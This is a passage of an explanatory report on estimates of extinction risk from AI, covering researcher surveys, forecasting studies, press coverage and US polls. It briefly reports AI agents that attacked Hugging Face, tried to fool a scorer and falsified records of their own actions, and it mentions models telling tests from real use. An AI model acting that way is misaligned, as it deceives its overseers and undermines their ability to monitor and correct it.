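The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. A journalist can therefore make the same survey sound nearly three times as alarming by reporting the mean instead of the median.

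The median can also mislead, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a few changed answers can move it from 5% to 10%. It doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If 49% had done so, the median would have been below 10% and would not have doubled.

### Different questions

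The outcomes in the table overlap only partly. A disaster that killed a billion people would count for the expert panel but not for the tournament, whose participants were estimating extinction. Researchers answering the AI Impacts survey, unlike the panel, could count an outcome in which people lived comfortably but permanently lost power over their future.

AI Impacts chose the wider outcome to include disasters that amount to the end of humanity even though some people survive. It admits that nobody can therefore tell how much of the answer stands for literal extinction. Respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, which is some evidence that the share is low. If a researcher's 10% consisted of 2% for extinction and 8% for disempowerment, a journalist who reported a 10% risk of extinction would exaggerate it fivefold.

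Some of the safety leaders explained how they had interpreted the same phrase. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. These two could expect similar futures and still give very different estimates.

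The AI Impacts question in the table has no deadline. Other respondents, chosen at random, got a version limited to the next 100 years or one limited to disasters resulting from people's inability to control AI. Both versions leave out some possible disasters, so both should get lower answers than the general question. But in 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the general one. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the higher answer to a narrower question shows that the group's opinion is not very firm.

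Estimates are also hard to compare when they depend on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if governments and companies neither regulate AI nor slow it down together.

The expert panel's two figures are also conditional, and neither is its overall estimate, but we can work out a rough one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's earlier forecasts included 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress. If we treat these expected shares of the panel as probabilities and assume a risk of between 2% and 10% in the remaining, moderate case, the overall risk is about 4% to 8%. That is the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, so the chance of extinction must be lower.

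Some surveys don't ask for a probability. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The two answers are compatible, since a person can call a 5% risk "very plausible" and still expect things to go well.

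Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry, though many think it fairly likely. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, while 11% named malicious use. The article treats this as a corrective to media hype, but somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance at some unknown date may well worry more about fraud next year. Respondents to AI Impacts ranked their concerns in much the same order, with 83% finding AI-made misinformation a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

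### Who answered

Most researchers invited to take an AI Impacts survey don't reply. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results overstate the field's concern.

The physicist Max Tegmark, citing the 2022 AI Impacts survey, wrote in Time that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk. The Swedish science journalist Maria Gunther objected in *Nej, varannan AI-forskare anser INTE att det är 10 procents risk* (2023) that AI Impacts had invited 4,271 people, 738 had replied, and only 162 had answered the question Tegmark cited. Of those, 90 had put the risk at 10% or more.

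AI Impacts gives many of its questions to a random subset of respondents so that it can ask more questions overall. A random sample of 162 is accurate to within about eight percentage points, so the sample size is a smaller problem than the 83% who never replied. They were not a random group, so those who did reply may not be representative. Tegmark also chose the version of the question about control, which got the highest answers.

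At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply to the AI Impacts survey as everyone else. They made up 51% of respondents in the 2024 results, so they would be about 34% of the field, since (2 × 34) ÷ (2 × 34 + 66) is about 51%. The survey would then have seriously overstated their share, but about a third of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more.

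AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect a smaller error. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Its best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people. They are very unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, but their median estimate was also 5%.

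This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it raises a doubt about expertise. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same estimate as the whole group, AI researchers' knowledge of AI may have little influence on the estimate.

Other gaps in the sample could bias the result in either direction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate in 2023 and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often and were more worried than the rest. Staff of frontier developers are probably under-represented because their companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its list from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That would make the predicted arrival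 of powerful AI earlier, but it could raise or lower the estimated risk.

The smaller groups are clearly skewed toward worry, because the safety leaders, like the developers' safety teams, are self-selected for concern. An audience at a Harvard event on the subject was more worried still. Before the event, its members gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though such figures describe the people who attend these events.

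In the Swedish survey, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, 60% to 80%. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure. The three professors make up 6% of the sample, and as colleagues they may have influenced one another.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers, whose answers were about the same as those of the human researchers of 2024. Language models are trained on text that people have written, including a good deal about p(doom) and probably some reports of earlier surveys, so the match adds almost no evidence.

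### One in how many?

People's estimates also depend on the format they are asked to use. In a survey of the public, the researchers who ran the 2022 tournament asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage. They showed others examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

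The obvious explanation is that asking for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, so someone who means "extremely unlikely" writes 1 or 5. AI Impacts doubts that this distorts its own results much. It argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that the many who wrote 10 or 50 probably did not mean a tiny fraction either. It adds that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest, whereas their estimates should be lower if careful thought made people realize they had meant a tiny chance.

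These are fair points about researchers, who work with probabilities more often than most people do. No one has shown that the lower answers are the accurate ones, and the example of lightning may have pulled them down. But the experiment shows that many members of the public have no stable number in mind, so polls that report the public's p(doom) as a percentage deserve very little weight as estimates of risk.

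### An eight-week argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would narrow disagreement among informed people about AI risk, as it should if they had only misunderstood one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts.

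Participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is stricter than AI Impacts' because a large and prosperous humanity permanently controlled by machines would not count.

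The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing the risk estimates by these figures gives roughly the chance of catastrophe each group expected if such AI existed, about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the worried, though medians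 do not divide exactly. Almost all of the disagreement was therefore about the later premises of the LessWrong argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the gap between the worried group's and the sceptics' risk estimates to different expectations about how soon AI would be far more capable than people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how difficult it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

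The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The name "sceptic" is therefore slightly misleading, because this group also saw a substantial chance of serious harm, though later and usually short of extinction.

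In forming these expectations, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in the real world.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a report by METR or a similar group that AI had gained dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether such a report had appeared would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics had asked for real demonstrations, and the Hugging Face attack was one, although the agents were trying to fool a scorer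 rather than to survive. By the sceptics' own account, such events should raise their estimates, but probably not by much. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who moves to about 3.4% after learning that a warning event has happened.

The events that each group found most informative included its own peers changing their minds. This is reasonable if the peers have learned something new. But people also tend to adopt their friends' views, so reasons that have little to do with AI could keep two communities' estimates far apart for years.

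### Knowledge and employers

Some people who worry about extinction from AI think their critics don't know the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for this. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

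The sample was small and not random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Researchers who don't know the vocabulary may also be unfamiliar with it because they aren't worried, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to learn the terms. Those who do learn them usually learn them from writers who believe in the danger. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers never worry, but it doesn't explain the disagreement among those who have looked into the danger. The eight-week argument is better evidence on this point, because the sceptics there studied for dozens of hours and still ended with an estimate of 0.12%.

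Where people work also seems to affect their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at frontier developers. The developers' staff see unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress.

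Superforecasters give low estimates of extinction risk, but they think a smaller AI disaster is likely. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In their written reasons, forecasters on the panel disagreed about whether harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier accidents to make governments act in time. Christiano and Yudkowsky have a similar dispute over how much people can learn from failures they survive.

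### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024, and again in September 2026, that policymakers should disregard all these probabilities. In their view, a forecast deserves trust if it rests on a record of similar events, a tested theory, or the forecaster's proven skill, and estimates of extinction from AI rest on none of these.

In the eight-week argument, the sceptics compared AI to ordinary technological change, while the worried group compared it to the arrival of humans among mammoths. These comparisons lead to very different estimates, and with no similar events to draw on, there is no rule for choosing between them.

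A theory can let people estimate a risk that has no precedent. Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid that has never hit anything because they know the laws of motion. Nobody has comparable laws for how a superintelligence would behave. Carlsmith's chain of six premises shows how a person's estimates fit together, but each estimate is still a guess.

Forecasters' skill with everyday questions is a poor guide to their skill with rare disasters. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, a hundred times too much. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is only 0.0001. Saying 70% rather than 60% about an election result that comes true reduces the penalty by 0.07, which is 700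 times as large. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of a hundred.

Superforecasters' record on AI is also mixed. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. A single result is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the groups with the lowest risk estimates understand the pace of progress best.

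AI Impacts defends the surveys on two grounds. First, people used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. That would reassure the public if it were true, but the surveys show that it is false. Second, governments can't avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build AI as fast as they like is betting that the danger is small, whether or not it writes down a probability. AI Impacts argues that if nobody has a reliable model, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide.

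The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Impacts itself says that its respondents' forecasts are often inconsistent and probably unreliable, and that they call for urgent further study more than action on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 10% estimate from a survey cannot be used in a cost-benefit calculation the way an insurer's accident rate can. But their argument applies equally to low estimates. A politician who dismisses the danger because superforecasters put it at 0.38% is relying on a number that is no better supported than Hubinger's.

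### An official assessment without odds

The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, gives no probability for loss of control over AI. Its second edition, published in February 2026, says that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It counts a situation as loss of control even if people could regain control at extreme cost, and it includes human extinction among the possible results.

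The panel was more definite about the systems of early 2026. It found early signs of abilities that could matter for loss of control, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. For that, an AI would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and prevent people from stopping it. The panel also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

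The panel reached this judgement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of those agents set out to falsify the records of their own actions, a form of evading oversight, though none showed a long plan. The attack is some evidence that these abilities have grown, but it does not contradict what the panel said about earlier models.

Scientists from many countries have to approve the report, so it is cautious and can contain only what most of them accept. Bengio, its chairman, is much more alarmed. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as calling the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Because the report describes the danger more mildly than he does, a reader can take its description as a minimum on which optimists and pessimists agree. It counts against both the claim that loss of control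 is pure fantasy and the claim that scientists agree it is coming.

### Between MIRI and zero

MIRI's position is far from that of most researchers. Its president, Nate Soares, calls the death of every human being the most likely outcome, according to Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, so he presumably puts its probability above 50%. The median researcher's estimate in 2024 was 10%. In terms of odds, 50% (1 to 1) is nine times as high as 10% (1 to 9). If Soares meant 95% (19 to 1), his odds would be 171 times as high as the median researcher's.

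The comparison is slightly unfair to MIRI, because the prediction in its leaders' book assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. A researcher's 10% could become 20% on the same assumption, as Hubinger's could, but that is still far from certain. Even among the safety leaders, only nine of 59 gave 70% or more, although critics of that survey said its guest list leaned towards a different part of the safety movement from MIRI's.

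Researchers also differ from MIRI over policy. Portfolio reports that when respondents to the 2024 survey were asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Only 9% wanted it to be much slower, the answer closest to the halt that MIRI calls for, though that was up from 5% a year earlier. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

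The median researcher's estimate is also well above zero. If only a fifth of the 10% stands for literal extinction, the resulting 2% would still be about five times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate. It would also be more than many sceptics regard as tolerable. One sceptic in the eight-week argument wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

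## How the press, politicians and the public have treated the warnings

Most people heard about the extinction warnings from the news rather than from surveys of AI researchers. The news has covered the warnings in two big waves. The first came in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the Statement on AI Risk, and the second began with Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

### Who counted as an expert

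In 2023 the Statement on AI Risk made news mainly because of who had signed it. The second wave started with a post by Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher. Prospect finds this odd, since his claims were years old, and suggests that the post may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI. The summer's break-ins probably also made the claims easier to believe.

Headlines presented the companies' staff as experts. *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (Science and Culture, 2026) gives several examples, including WIRED's "Why So Many AI Researchers Think the Machines Could Kill Everyone". Prospect quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who calls the warnings unsubstantiated claims of power, objecting to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists uncritically believe people from the industry whether they promise paradise or doom, and ignore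 the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Prospect's example is the BBC's *Newsnight*. On September 9, Geoffrey Hinton told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and she answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The obvious next question was how anyone could arrive at such a number.

An older study supports Bender's complaint. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford, examined 760 British news articles about AI and found that about a third of their sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for September 2026, so claims about the balance of that month's coverage rest on examples.

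Bender is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on how societies would respond to it, but her wider argument is weaker. The newsletter *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes a book that calls enthusiasts and doomsayers "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that very powerful AI is inevitable. But a belief shared by both camps can still be true, just as two doctors can agree on a diagnosis and disagree about the treatment. The book also calls the evidence for the doomsayers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent, but it came out in 2025, before agents broke into Hugging Face.

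Sceptics also published objections in September. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) wrote that he feared people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he feared AI itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rebuked the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper for a segment about extinction by 2030. However, much of this criticism appeared as opinion while the warnings led the news, so many readers will have encountered the objections as personal views rather than as news.

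The sceptics' arguments have also changed. In the first wave, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that uncertainty grows so quickly the further ahead we look that planning for a far-off catastrophe is impractical, and that society should deal with deepfakes and facial recognition instead. After the summer of 2026, sceptics had specific incidents to explain. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the cycle that followed, in which a breathless report of agents misbehaving leads within days to a "debunking" that blames poor programming or bad security. The article also questions p(doom) figures, but it argues that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

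The debate also seems to have narrowed. An essay from the first wave, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, described three camps: those who feared a distant catastrophe, those who wanted to repair present harms, and those who saw AI as a contest for profit or national security. By September 2026, according to Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that saying so is marketing. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), Bender similarly complains that the media let people decide only whether the super-machines are good or bad, and never whether anyone is really building them.

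WIRED tried something broader in November, when it asked ten experts from fields such as computer security, biotechnology, economics and education what worried them. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises six of the answers:

- Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute fears that unreliable models will end up helping to run nuclear systems.
- Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, fears that people will use AI to develop dangerous pathogens.
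- Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders.
- Yoshua Bengio warns about the concentration of power and wants the most advanced development to slow down.
- Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project worries about new jobs that come without social protection.
- John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, sees students turning to AI before they have tried to solve a problem themselves.

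Extinction comes up once in that summary, when Khlaaf says that people often discuss it without quantifiable evidence. Most of the ten nevertheless thought that safeguards were falling behind the technology. The panel reasonably meets Bender's demand for "many different kinds of expertise", but a magazine that picks ten people from different fields will get different worries, and the variety is weak evidence of how serious each one is.

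### Percentages in the news

The 2023 statement gave no probability, so journalists who wanted one took it from surveys. This popularised the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk, which was based on 162 answers. In 2026 the number in the headlines was Hubinger's personal estimate of "more than 10%". Readers can criticise a survey's sample and question, but his estimate had neither. Big Technology says that adding a percentage makes such guesses "seem math-based". It also says that many in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid, and that dismissing their fears would be unwise.

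Popular coverage was even less careful. *Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă omenirea?*, a Romanian retelling of a Daily Mail feature, describes an AI apocalypse hour by hour. The Mail's writer had consulted experts and asked AI systems what would happen. Chatbots are trained on a lot of science fiction, so they can produce a vivid timetable whether or not the event is likely. The article says Paul Christiano warned that AI might try to take over the world within three years, but omits that he put the chance of losing control at 15%. It then lists warnings from Hinton about a major attack within two years, Bill Gates about a billion deaths, Amodei about a botnet and Hubinger about the death of everyone, as if all four were describing the same event.

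More serious publications sometimes overreached too. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) drew two lessons from the summer's reports: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." The reported incidents are a reasonable argument for regulation but much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

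### What the polls asked

Five national polls measured Americans' views of AI in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports one by Reuters and Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and NORC. The other two are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

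| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | "Almost certain" 17%; significant 20%; moderate 26% |
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Pace of AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | 1,277 adults, online | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
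| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Adults | Pace of AI development | "Too fast" 64%; "about right" 27%; "too slow" 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%; somewhat 35%; not so or not at all 25% |

Only Politico and Quinnipiac asked about the end of humanity, and their headline figures are less dramatic than they look. Politico's 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate", a word that could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another. Without them the figure is 37%. Quinnipiac's 73% measures concern, and people can be very concerned about extinction even if they think it very unlikely. The words "could potentially" in its question also make it hard to say no.

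Polls that word the question differently get different results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. But in a Yahoo and YouGov poll reported by Android Central, 53% said it was "somewhat or very likely" that AI will destroy humanity. Different dates and samples may explain part of the gap. The word "somewhat" probably explains another part, because it lets people agree without committing themselves to much. The Yahoo and YouGov poll also found that 60% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change.

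When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS found the same order. The companies' most publicised warnings in September, however, were about autonomous AI.

This anxiety predates September. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, commissioned by a group that favours caution. About three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 72% of voters wanted to slow its development. In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adult citizens already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Reuters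 and Ipsos found that the share who see a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but a change that small could be due to chance.

### Believing the warning, distrusting the speaker

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Because these shares add up to 147%, at least 47% must both share the leaders' stated fear and distrust them.

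This combination is sensible. Trusting someone can mean thinking they are honest, competent, or concerned for other people's interests. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone can accept that Amodei is honest and still not want him in charge of the danger, just as a patient will probably believe a surgeon who admits to a serious mistake but look for a different surgeon.

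CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, large majorities said AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power and to replace workers. To people who already think badly of the companies, a warning that their technology is dangerous sounds like an admission and confirms what they suspected. But an admission deserves extra belief only when it hurts the person who makes it, and critics such as Andrew Ng argue that these warnings help the companies.

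Many people may not get their ideas about AI's dangers from the companies. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody. "People relate to that," he said, though his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But two-thirds of respondents in the May CBS poll doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately.

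### Why a majority is not evidence

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) correctly notes that these beliefs don't become true because the public holds them. But a large majority can be evidence in some circumstances, which the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785. If 1,001 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 26% of the time. If they all copy one person's answer, the majority is only as likely to be right as that person.

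Public opinion on extinction from AI meets neither of Condorcet's conditions. Nobody has had practice at judging such events, so there is no reason to think the average person does better than chance. People's judgements are also not independent, since millions saw the same posts and films. A poll in which 73% were unconcerned would be an equally poor guide to the risk.

There is also some doubt about how firmly people hold these beliefs. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of voters thought so and also named AI as one of their two most important issues. The other 25% did not name it. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore treated AI as a leading issue, scarcely more than the 6% of all voters who did.

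People can care about an issue they rank third, so the title of Jain's article goes too far in saying that these voters don't care. They may also feel helpless. Theusch said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Axios suggests another explanation, which is that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, and so find it hard to stay afraid of it. The poll took place before the Hugging Face attack, so AI may have moved up voters' lists since.

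### Two studies of persuasion

Critics of the warnings predict that stories about extinction will make people care less about the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm, or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

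This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi, who had registered their plans in advance, chose at random who read which headlines, so the headlines must have caused the difference. But the experiment didn't test how editors choose front-page stories or how politicians schedule parliamentary time, and the warnings could still crowd out other subjects in those settings. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thinks something like this has happened among people who discuss AI. When a listener at one of her talks said that the immediate risks were already well known, she replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction," according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*.

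The second study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Soares, of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that AI could kill everyone. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them estimated, before and after the event, the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

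The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few changed answers near the middle could raise the median by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up. They may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may not yet have known the objections. The results fit either explanation, and two experts are too few to show a trend.

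The audience had chosen to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its views were not typical. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 audience members agreed with the sentence in the Statement on AI Risk, compared with 70% of voters in the YouGov survey of July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Timing may explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

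The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The result still suggests that an hour of argument can shift the views of interested newcomers to the subject, but a good speaker on the other side might have shifted them the other way.

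Appeals to authority may work less well. In its first round of tests, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) told people to worry about catastrophe because others had issued warnings, and concluded that this did not make a plausible case. The same people supported all six proposed regulations, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### How politicians responded

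Politicians' opinions do not divide neatly along party lines. The Straits Times reports that Bernie Sanders, a senator on the left, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, have both called for federal action. Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" months before Coxon resigned. In September he proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw developing superintelligence.

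Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. He has dismissed the existential warnings, and in mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. His administration prefers voluntary measures. At the end of September, major AI companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The first wave of warnings also led to voluntary measures, when seven companies made safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023.

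Trump's supporters can say that an American ban would not bind China, and that a voluntary review can start at once, without years of argument in Congress. But a company can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes expensive, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Sanders's ban would not have that weakness, but it would require a legal definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply, and it would give up the benefits of such a system because of a danger that nobody can measure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the world, and 23% disagreed. Far fewer would go as far as Sanders. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

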